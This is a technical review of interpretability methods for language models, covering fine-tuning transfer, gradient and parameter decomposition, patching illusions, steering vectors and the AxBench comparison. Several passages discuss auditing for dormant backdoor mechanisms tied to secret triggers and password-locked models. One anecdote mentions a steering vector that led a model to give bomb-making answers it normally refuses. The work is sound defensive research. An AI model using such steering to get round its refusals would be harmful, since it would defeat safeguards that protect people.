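The untrained models are a good control because training on one example did affect them. In an untrained RoBERTa-large, the average transfer was 2.6 within a class and 3.3 between classes when the two words shared a token, but about −0.1 when they did not. In the trained version, transfer between classes was close to zero even when the words shared a token. This method therefore separates learned from unlearned structure more clearly than the automatic label scores for SAEs, which were similar for the largest trained and random transformers.

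The third test used filler-gap constructions, which are sentences such as "I know who the man liked", where "who" supplies the missing object of "liked". Rozner and Shain trained Pythia 1.4B to continue such a sentence with "him" instead of a full stop, then tested it on other filler-gap constructions. As a control, they used nearly identical sentences without a gap, such as "I know that the man liked". In the fully trained model, $\mathcal{R}$ was 0.90 higher for the filler-gap sentences than for the controls.

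They repeated the test on 13 checkpoints saved during Pythia's training. Hardly anything transferred at the start, and at step 512 the change spread about equally to sentences with and without a gap. By step 2,000 the model had begun to distinguish the two. The step 512 result is an especially useful control because it shows that a change can spread widely before the model has learned the distinction. The test took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one graphics card.

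The training needs no labels, but Rozner and Shain used labelled examples to choose the learning rate and the number of steps, then tested those settings on separate sentences. The method worked less well on words with several tokens. For RoBERTa-large, the "-er" score was 0.98 for single-token words and 0.80 for multi-token words. Training the model to write "blue" in place of words like "taller" still gave a score of 0.74, so some of the transfer comes from the surrounding sentence rather than the ending.

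Comparing activations often separated the classes as well as fine-tuning did. At each model's best layer, the cosine similarity between activations gave a higher "-er" score than fine-tuning in all five models, and a higher score for word meanings in two. But Rozner and Shain chose each layer after seeing the results, and similar activations do not show that the model uses what they have in common.

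### What transfer between examples measures

A short calculation shows what fine-tuning adds to a comparison of activations. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-odds of "glam" over "duck" on sentence $i$ with respect to the weights. One small step of ordinary gradient descent on sentence $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the log-odds on sentence $j$ by about

$$\mathcal{R}_{ij} \approx \eta\, g_i\cdot g_j.$$

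For a single weight matrix at a single position, the gradient is $\boldsymbol{\delta}\mathbf{h}^\top$. Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation entering the matrix, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the rate at which the log-odds change with each number leaving it. The product is therefore

$$g_i\cdot g_j = (\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}_j)(\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j).$$

Comparing activations measures only $\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{h}_j$. Transfer also requires the matrix's output to matter in a similar way in both sentences. Rozner and Shain use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient, so the formula describes their experiments only roughly.

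The formula also implies a weakness, which is that transfer can follow features of the activations that the model did not use before the training step. If two sentences have British spelling and the model encodes this without using it, their activations are still more alike. A training step on one sentence then affects the other more, because the step itself makes the matrix respond to the spelling. This may be why transfer followed shared tokens in the untrained models.

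Liu, Li and Wu's *Perturbation Probing* (2026) changes the prompt rather than the weights to find important neurons. For example, it swaps digits in an arithmetic problem and records how each neuron's value changes. It calculates a neuron's importance by multiplying this change by the neuron's direct effect on the choice between two sets of possible next tokens. It changes weights only afterwards, to check the selected neurons. Setting a neuron's output weights to zero, as it does in this check, has exactly the same effect as setting the neuron's value to zero.

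### Finding directions in the gradients

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces L3D, a method for finding a few weight directions that make up all the gradients, rather than comparing gradients in pairs. For each input, L3D uses the model's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference and calculates the gradient $g$ of the divergence between the two outputs with respect to the weights. It needs a reference because a model's divergence from its own current output is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

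L3D then treats these gradients much as an SAE treats activations. One matrix, $V_{\text{in}}$, converts a gradient into a list of strengths, and L3D keeps only the largest, typically a tenth of those in a batch. Another matrix, $V_{\text{out}}$, rebuilds the gradient from them. Training minimises

$$\frac{\lVert g - V_{\text{out}}\Lambda V_{\text{in}}\,g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert},$$

where $\Lambda$ removes the small strengths. Each column of $V_{\text{out}}$ is a direction in which a researcher can change the weights, and L3D restricts these directions to low-rank matrices to save memory.

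In a toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, L3D found one weight direction for each feature, although the reconstruction error was 19%. Changing the weights along a feature's direction mainly affected the network's output on inputs containing that feature. This also worked in a deeper network that squared each of its inputs, but the error was 32% and larger changes began to affect other outputs.

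Chrisman and colleagues then decomposed one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 directions. One had the most effect after the word "Thank", where the model was about to write "you". Another had the most effect after "Once upon a time" and similar phrases. Both are easy to interpret, but the reconstruction error was 40%, and they did not measure the effect of changing the language model's weights.

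L3D learns its directions from gradients over a dataset, so it can miss a computation that the dataset rarely or never triggers. It also considers only very small weight changes, and Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that some computations may look different further from the original weights.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, whereas L3D reconstructs gradients, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also notes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which looks for parts that add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. In the paper's example, a single direction in the space of all weights might store the fact that the sky is blue,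 even if this involves neurons in several layers. Removing the part that stores this fact should change the output when the model uses the fact and have no effect otherwise.

Every APD part was as large as the whole model, and the researcher had to guess how many parts would be active at once. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces of the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$, each belonging to one weight matrix. A learned function gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 on every input. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, and penalises both high importance and any resulting change in the output. Partly or fully removing a piece with an importance of 0 on some input should therefore leave the output for that input unchanged.

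This rule helps with the blue and red squares and circles, for which an SAE prefers one latent per object. A piece $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$ responds in proportion to the dot product of $\mathbf{v}$ with the activation. If the activations are sums of a colour and a shape, then for any piece

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{red square} + \text{blue circle},$$

where each name stands for the piece's response to that object. No piece can respond to blue squares alone, since the left side would be 1 and the right side 0. A piece that the method marks as important only for blue squares would also respond to some other object, and leaving it switched on there would change the output unless something later removed the effect.

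The narrowest possible pieces respond to two objects, such as both squares or both blue shapes. Those are the properties the model uses. But a piece can also respond positively to blue squares and negatively to red circles. Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports pieces that took part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the response.

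The VPD method adds a search for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, it started with 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position. Across runs with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, so allowing more pieces did not make VPD split them more finely. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the latents they had.

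The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with importance above zero, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. They also searched for harmful combinations of the other pieces. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can ruin the output. VPD needed fewer active pieces than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objective.

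VPD can show how a model moves information as well as what it represents. An attention layer compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine which positions to take information from. Bushnaq and colleagues found one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights that together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention. The two pieces worked across several of the layer's attention heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. A list of directions in the residual stream would not show this mechanism.

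Limited evidence also suggests that one can edit a model through its pieces. In the hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better when restricted to a single piece whose description mentioned only German.

All these decompositions depend on a dataset, because they define importance by what the model needs on the training text. A mechanism that activates only on a secret phrase would have an importance of zero on any text without the phrase. Unlike an SAE, VPD can't leave the mechanism out, because its pieces and a leftover matrix must add up to the original weights. An auditor would therefore know to look in the leftover matrix and in the pieces that seem unimportant, but the decomposition would not identify the mechanism or separate it from everything else there.

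### Is noise on activations the same as noise on weights?

A commenter on Heimersheim's proposal argued that adding Gaussian noise to a model's activations is almost the same as adding Gaussian noise to its parameters, because neural networks are almost linear. If so, experiments on activations might already show most of what random weight changes could.

For one matrix at one position, the claim is exactly right, provided that the activation noise goes into the matrix's output. Let $E$ be a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$. Adding it to the weights $W$ gives

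$$(W + E)\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{h} + E\mathbf{h},$$

and $E\mathbf{h}$ is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert$. This does not require the rest of the network to be linear.

The equivalence fails across several positions or prompts. The same $E$ acts on all of them, so the noise at two positions has a correlation equal to the cosine similarity of their activations. Weight noise therefore affects similar inputs similarly. Independent activation noise at each position would have a correlation of zero, and a single random vector added everywhere would have a correlation of one, however similar the activations are.

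The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. $W$ multiplies any noise added to $\mathbf{h}$, so the noise at the matrix's output is stronger along the directions that $W$ amplifies. Noise added to the weights is not stronger along those directions. Adding noise to every weight in the model also perturbs every layer, whereas the activation experiments usually perturb only one.

The assumption that networks are almost linear is reasonable for very small changes. Adila and colleagues also derive their correspondence for small changes, with errors that grow as the square of the change. But the perturbation experiments find features by making changes large enough to leave an activation plateau, which a linear network would not have. The argument from near-linearity therefore fails for these experiments, although noise on activations is a fair substitute for noise on the weights just before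 them, at one position.

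## What can a strong response fail to tell us?

Pushing a model's activations along some direction can strongly change its later activations or its text for reasons that have little to do with how the model handles ordinary text. So a strong response alone doesn't show that the model uses that direction to represent a concept.

### Pathways that are normally dormant

Researchers often test a direction $\mathbf{v}$ by patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then replace the part of one activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}$ with the corresponding part of the other activation $\mathbf{h}'$:

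$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

If the output changes to match the other prompt, $\mathbf{v}$ seems to carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can be an illusion.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the third number from a run on 5, the activation becomes $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output is 5, as it should be.

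We now patch along $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which does not involve the third number. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $\mathbf{v}$, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch works because the first number differs between the inputs and the second can affect the output. Patching either number alone would leave the output at 1.

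Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model can fill in the missing name, "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability mainly to attention heads and found little contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in that MLP's neuron values that seemed to encode which name came first. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect.

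Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero shrank this reduction to 13.5%. Patching all the MLP's neurons at once slightly strengthened the preference. DAS could also find an effective direction when the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, so its success is poor evidence that the MLP had learned anything about the order of names.

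### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers but reject the word "illusion". They regard these pathways as facts about the network that a good method should discover.

They also argue that the test is faulty, because the direction that really carries the signal in the copying network, $(0, 0, 1)$, fails it. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. This result depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length one raises the output to the full 5, but the same happens with the illusory direction, because removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves a vector that points the same way as $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. The test therefore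 fails to pick out the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the axes would make the illusory direction look like the right one. They base their case on real models, in which attention heads and MLP layers seem to do different jobs. Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. But several parts of a model usually contribute to one prediction, so a shift of almost half from a single MLP is still large.

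The two sides later came closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). Its abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches".

Most perturbation experiments are less prone to this problem because they perturb the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found no part of GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that leaves all later components unaffected. Intervening on a direction they found there reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model usually scored the wrong name higher. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the most relevant attention heads.

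A search like MELBO can still find a dormant pathway, and more easily than patching can. Patching needs the first number in the copying network to differ between the inputs, whereas MELBO makes its own change. The push of length 1 that changes the output most is about $(0, 0.89, 0.45)$, which mostly changes the number that is always zero.

An auditor may want to find dormant pathways, because a behaviour that depends on a secret trigger is also dormant on ordinary text. The trigger can activate that behaviour, but no input to the copying network can make the second number nonzero. We can't tell from the size of the response whether any input would activate a pathway.

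### Searches that prefer the wrong pathway

To see how often a search would take such a route, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on any test prompt, but an unusual activation could switch them on. Liu and Chen could also turn the pathways off, so they knew which patches depended on them.

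One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the successful DAS patches got most of their effect from these pathways. For the choice between "is" and "are", the share ranged from less than 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen suggest that GPT-2 made little use of the planted pathways because it already had a strong signal for singular and plural.

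On the pronoun task, checking whether the patched activation was unusually far from natural ones did worse than chance as a safeguard in all four models. The reason is that patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the model's decision. This is awkward for perturbation methods, which treat a large effect from a small push as a sign of a feature.

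Liu and Chen propose a different check. They hold every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The check was good at identifying successes that used the wrong pathway when individual neurons left their usual range (AUC 0.82–1.00). It did much worse in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual (0.39–0.70).

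In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches of the usual kinds relied on neurons outside their range. The exception was a test on Qwen2.5-7B in which Liu and Chen made DAS avoid the direction it had first found and the main direction of variation. In that test, 49 of the 154 successful patches on the "is" or "are" task relied on such neurons, though nobody knows whether these patches used the wrong mechanism. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

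### Hundreds of directions with one effect

Even a direction that works through the model's normal pathway may be one of many that would do so. For example, one researcher found more than 800 perpendicular vectors that make Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat write code. The researcher started with a MELBO vector of length 7. With this vector, the model responded to a question about how to build a bomb by writing a Python class called "Bomb". The researcher then searched for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that led to nearly the same average activation at layer 16, and repeated the search, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

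Most of the vectors up to the 800s produced code, usually in Python. After about the 1,000th, most led to refusals or to answers the model would normally refuse to give. A small model seems unlikely to have 800 separate concepts of code.

One explanation is that the vectors share a small component along a single direction $\mathbf{g}$, the one that most increases the model's tendency to write code. Perpendicular vectors can share a component in this way, as $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both do along $(1, 0)$. The squares of their cosine similarities to $\mathbf{g}$ can add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share it equally, each has a similarity of at most

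$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{800}} \approx 0.035.$$

A vector of length 20 would then have a component of about 0.7 along $\mathbf{g}$, which might be enough to produce code.

This explanation fits the vectors' lengths. The later vectors were up to about 20 long, and those the researcher shortened to 7 stopped working. It also fits the results of averaging them. The average of the first 20 vectors led to a refusal, but averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 gives a vector only about 4.5 long. When the researcher scaled such averages back up, the model wrote code again.

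If the explanation were complete, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make this model write code, because that many would have a large enough component along $\mathbf{g}$ by chance. This would be easy to check. It is also unclear why the rest of each vector, which is nearly all of its length, disturbs the model so little. Uniformly random pushes have a weak effect in GPT-2, which suggests that later layers may ignore much of that remainder.

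Another reader pointed out that the layers in between can turn perpendicular changes into similar ones. The reader added different code vectors while the model processed "How do I feed the cat?" and found that the activations at layer 16 were close to parallel, while random vectors produced activations that were much less alike. So the convergence carries over to a new prompt, but it does not explain why so many of these vectors exist, because the search had selected them for producing similar activations at layer 16. The two explanations are compatible, because layers that respond mainly to $\mathbf{g}$ would produce this convergence.

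Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. For small pushes, the effect of a steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ is about $J\mathbf{v}$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. If $J$ sends some other vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ to zero, then

$$J(\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0) = J\mathbf{v},$$

so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and behaviour alone cannot show which of them represents the concept.

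Their experiments support this claim less well than the algebra does. Adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness hardly changed the scores that classifiers gave the resulting text. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it clearly changed the model's next-token scores. For formality in a Qwen model, the added vector moved these scores by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for the steering vector. The classifier results therefore mainly suggest that classifier scores are a coarse measure.

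The argument also applies less to MELBO, which fixes the length of the vector. Any part of the vector that has no effect uses up length that could go to a part that does, so the search tends to remove it. The search can still return a mixture of directions that each have an effect.

### Activations the model never produces

Perturbing an activation can give it a value that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods do this, including patching with the difference between two averages, the same calculation researchers use to make contrastive directions.

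They show the danger with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The activations for A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those for B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The contrastive vector from B to A is therefore $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. One neuron in the next layer computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is zero for all four natural activations.

Adding the vector to the first B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The neuron's value rises to 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. The neurons that normally identify A stay at zero, so the result depends entirely on this neuron, which is never active on natural inputs. Adding the same vector to the other B activation also produces A, but through one of the usual neurons. Whether a contrastive direction works through the network's normal mechanism can thus depend on the prompt.

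Superposition makes this concern more serious. If natural activations are sums of a few features, most points between two natural activations are not natural. For example, the midpoint between the activations for a French poem and an English match report would contain all the features of both texts at half strength. Heimersheim has noted that the perturbed activations in many of his plateau experiments should therefore have left the natural distribution quickly, which makes the model's stability in those experiments more puzzling.

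How much this matters depends on the claim. The Minecraft vector shows that Qwen can answer ordinary questions as if they were about the game. This holds even if no text would produce the same activation. The vector is weaker evidence that Qwen represents Minecraft the same way when it reads about the game. To support that claim, a researcher also has to examine the activations that real prompts produce, as *Power Steering* did by measuring how strongly arithmetic prompts activated its best vector.

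### When is the concept active, and what is it?

A response on one prompt shows what happens when a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations. To learn when the model produces that vector without intervention, the researcher has to run the model on other text and measure its activations.

The direction that works best for pushing may not be the best one for this measurement. Suppose a model has two features, the first along $(1, 0)$ and the second along $(0.6, 0.8)$. When only the second is active, at strength 1, the activation's projection onto $(1, 0)$ is 0.6, so the first wrongly appears to be present. Projecting onto $(0.8, -0.6)$ instead gives 0 for this activation and 0.8 when only the first feature is active at strength 1. With thousands of overlapping features, no single projection can remove all the interference.

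A strong response also doesn't tell us what to name the vector. If a vector makes the model answer a question about bombs with a Python class, it could stand for code, for Python or for avoiding a refusal. The average of the first three code vectors led the model to give bomb-making instructions in plain prose, so "write code" may not fully describe even these vectors. The researcher reports that code also appeared on other types of prompt, which makes the name more plausible. A good test would be to use the name to predict what the vector will do on new prompts, including some where the possible names imply different answers.

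A set of strong directions also doesn't show which behaviours the search missed. An SAE's reconstruction error gives some idea of what its latents leave out, but MELBO returns as many vectors as the researcher requests, and the planted swap of addition and multiplication shows that it can miss a behaviour entirely. Repeating the search would give a rough idea of what remains. If two independent searches each found 20 behaviours and 10 were the same, the method biologists use to estimate animal populations would suggest about 40 in total. But that method assumes that all behaviours are equally easy to find, and the ones an auditor fears most may be the hardest to find.

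A high exponent $p$ is not enough to identify a feature either, because an automated search can find directions that have one but do not otherwise behave like features.

### How data-free is the approach?

Every version of Heimersheim's approach uses some text, although he calls it "close to data-free". The experiments need anchor prompts because the response depends on where the perturbation starts. For example, GPT-2 had plateaus around real activations but not around artificial ones.

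The 33 contrastive directions that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested required about a thousand pairs of prompts, each chosen to differ in a concept the researchers had already picked. That is far less data than the 400 million tokens in the Qwen SAE experiment, but an SAE doesn't need anyone to name the concepts first. The best evidence that models respond more strongly to some directions than others therefore comes from concepts that people chose.

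MELBO doesn't need labelled pairs, but its prompt still influences what it finds. Many of the vectors Mack learned from arithmetic problems produced variations on worked solutions. A person or another language model must also read the outputs, and is more likely to recognise a familiar behaviour than an alien one. When researchers choose the best of several hundred vectors by its score on test questions, as Mack did with the password-locked model, they also rely on the answers to those questions as data.

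Unlike SAE training, perturbation does not weight concepts by how often they occur, so "frequency-free" would describe it more accurately than "data-free".

### Are features directions at all?

All these methods could work as intended and still find the wrong kind of thing. In a discussion of Heimersheim's proposal, one critic expected perturbation to provide useful information about a model but not to match its true features one to one. The critic doubted that those features must exist in activation space, and cited Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument that activation-based methods may be bound to fail.

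Another reader replied that most of that argument is about dependence on data. The reader thought a nearly data-free method might avoid the first three of the four problems, but was unsure about the fourth, which concerns the by-products of a computation. Heimersheim agreed that the arguments mostly count against methods based on datasets rather than activation space itself.

Testing directions without a dataset answers only part of the objection, because it does not help if the model's units are not directions. The model might, for instance, represent weekdays along a curve, or use separate regions of activation space, each with its own local directions. A push can have a strong effect in either case, but the same direction may mean something different when the push starts from another activation.

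The critic also argued that a trained model may contain leftovers from earlier in training, so its representations may not have settled into the tidy features that a theory predicts. The critic suggested that studying how structure develops during training might be more useful. Heimersheim accepted that no network will be perfectly clean, but said nobody yet knows whether this is a minor or a major problem. He welcomed work on both approaches.

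Someone else suggested training models with a penalty when their components read from or write to many channels of the residual stream. Training would then favor keeping common concepts in a few channels. Heimersheim also supports this, partly because such models could provide known features for testing other methods.

The experiments on Gemma-2-9B offer some evidence that directions keep their role across the model's activation space. Contrastive directions had an average exponent well above 2 whether the anchor prompts came from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code. If the directions mattered only near the prompts used to build them, the exponent should have fallen toward 2 on some of these texts. Some individual concepts could still depend on the region, because the average covers hundreds of pairs. The next step would be to compare the exponents of the same pair from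 very different starting points.

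## Which approach works better for detecting a concept and for changing behaviour?

Researchers detect a concept by measuring how far an activation points along a direction, and steer the model by pushing the activation along that direction to change what the model does. Dictionary learning might be better at detection, since an SAE describes activations, and perturbation might be better at steering, since it selects directions by their effects. But most of the evidence concerns concepts that researchers chose in advance.

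### Why a good detector can steer badly

Take the earlier model with one feature along $(1, 0)$ and another along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ detects the first feature without interference from the second. But it is a mixture of the two:

$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25\,(1, 0) - 0.75\,(0.6, 0.8).$$

Pushing along it strengthens the first feature and suppresses the second, which may have nothing to do with the change the researcher wants.

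In high dimensions, suppose that activations with and without a concept have the means $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ and vary around them with the same covariance $\Sigma$. A standard linear detector is then

$$\mathbf{w} = \Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0),$$

while the contrastive direction is just $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1 - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns the detector away from directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a range of directions between these two, with every push adjusted to have the same side effect on unrelated text. The best direction for detection was not the best one for steering. The best steering direction depended on the concept, the layer and the texts, and was sometimes neither of the two but something in between.

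An SAE can partly avoid this conflict because each latent has an encoder direction for detection and a decoder direction for steering.

A detector may also follow a direction that the model doesn't use, like the one for British spelling in the earlier example. Detectors trained on labelled data do seem to pick up such directions. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted them to directions in which perturbations have a large effect on later computation, they became much better at steering the model, especially in early and middle layers, and lost little of their ability to detect concepts.

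*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that, across 24 groups of concepts, contrastive vectors worked best when the concept could be decoded from the activation with the model's own output matrix. They failed for some concepts that only a more flexible classifier could detect.

A direction that detects a concept well can be poor at changing behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tried to control which of two conflicting instructions a Llama model followed, such as one asking for JSON and another for plain text. The direction that best separated the two sides scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of detectors trained on individual conflicts scored 0.530.

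### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of both tasks. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 answers that contained it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. The methods that needed labelled examples learned from these answers. The detection test also included passages that used a related word in a different sense.

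To test steering, Wu and colleagues used each method to alter the model while it answered ten general instructions. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 settings, used half the instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and tested it on the other half.

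The table gives averages over two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For detection, an AUC of 0.5 is chance level. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a low-rank change to its weights. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both tasks at once.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
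| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe, a classifier trained on activations, detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. Choosing SAE latents by how well they detected the labelled examples raised their detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve their steering.

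Counting words alone gave an AUC of 0.914, so this detection test is weak evidence about what the model represents. A harder version, in which only about 1% of passages contained the concept, is more informative. On that version, in layer 10 of the smaller model, the difference of means had an F1 score of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for word counts and 0.28 for SAE latents.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs because most of the other methods learned from labelled examples, while the SAE depended on an automatic label that may have been wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the SAE's scores. Later researchers have therefore tested how well SAEs can steer with more carefully chosen and labelled latents.

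### Perturbing latents to see what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, choose latents by their effects. They use the logit lens to find the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction should promote. Then they strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the model becomes more likely to write one of those tokens. The output score is

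$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked of these tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma was most active on the word "primary", but its output score was close to zero. Pushing it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81, and pushing it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. High output scores were most common in the last third of the layers, while latents in the first half mostly reflected the input. Few latents both reflected the input and had a high output score.

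Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, which raised the steering score on AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with AxBench's original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which are much lower than their own unfiltered scores. The filter also discards concepts without a suitable latent, whereas the baselines were scored on all of them.

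*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) improved steering in all three models tested by choosing latents based on how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were often not the best for producing it.

However, a latent with a low output score may still affect the model's computation. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low as both input and output latents, perhaps because they contribute to intermediate steps. The test also measures a latent's effect only on the tokens that the logit lens links to it, so it would miss other effects.

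### Labels that include the output

The same approach can correct a latent's label. The usual label describes the passages that activate the latent, so it is input-centred. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared it with two output-centred labels. The first describes the tokens that the latent's direction promotes according to the logit lens. The second requires perturbing the model. They amplify the latent on 32 random prompts and describe the tokens whose scores change most.

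For example, one feature was active on text about business competition but promoted the concept of war in the output. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An auditor who saw only the input-centred label could not have predicted how pushing on the feature would change the output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the latent more strongly on average than the other five. In the output test, a judge model was given three sets of texts, one produced by amplifying the latent and two by amplifying other latents, and had to pick the set that matched the description.

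Input-centred descriptions usually did better on the input test and output-centred ones on the output test, sometimes by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining them worked best, improving on the best single method by 6–10% on both tests in Gemma-2. Even so, the judge matched the best descriptions to the right texts only about 66% of the time for residual-stream latents and 45–50% for MLP latents, compared with 33% by chance.

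They also compared by hand the input- and output-centred labels of 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23% the output-centred label was more general. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

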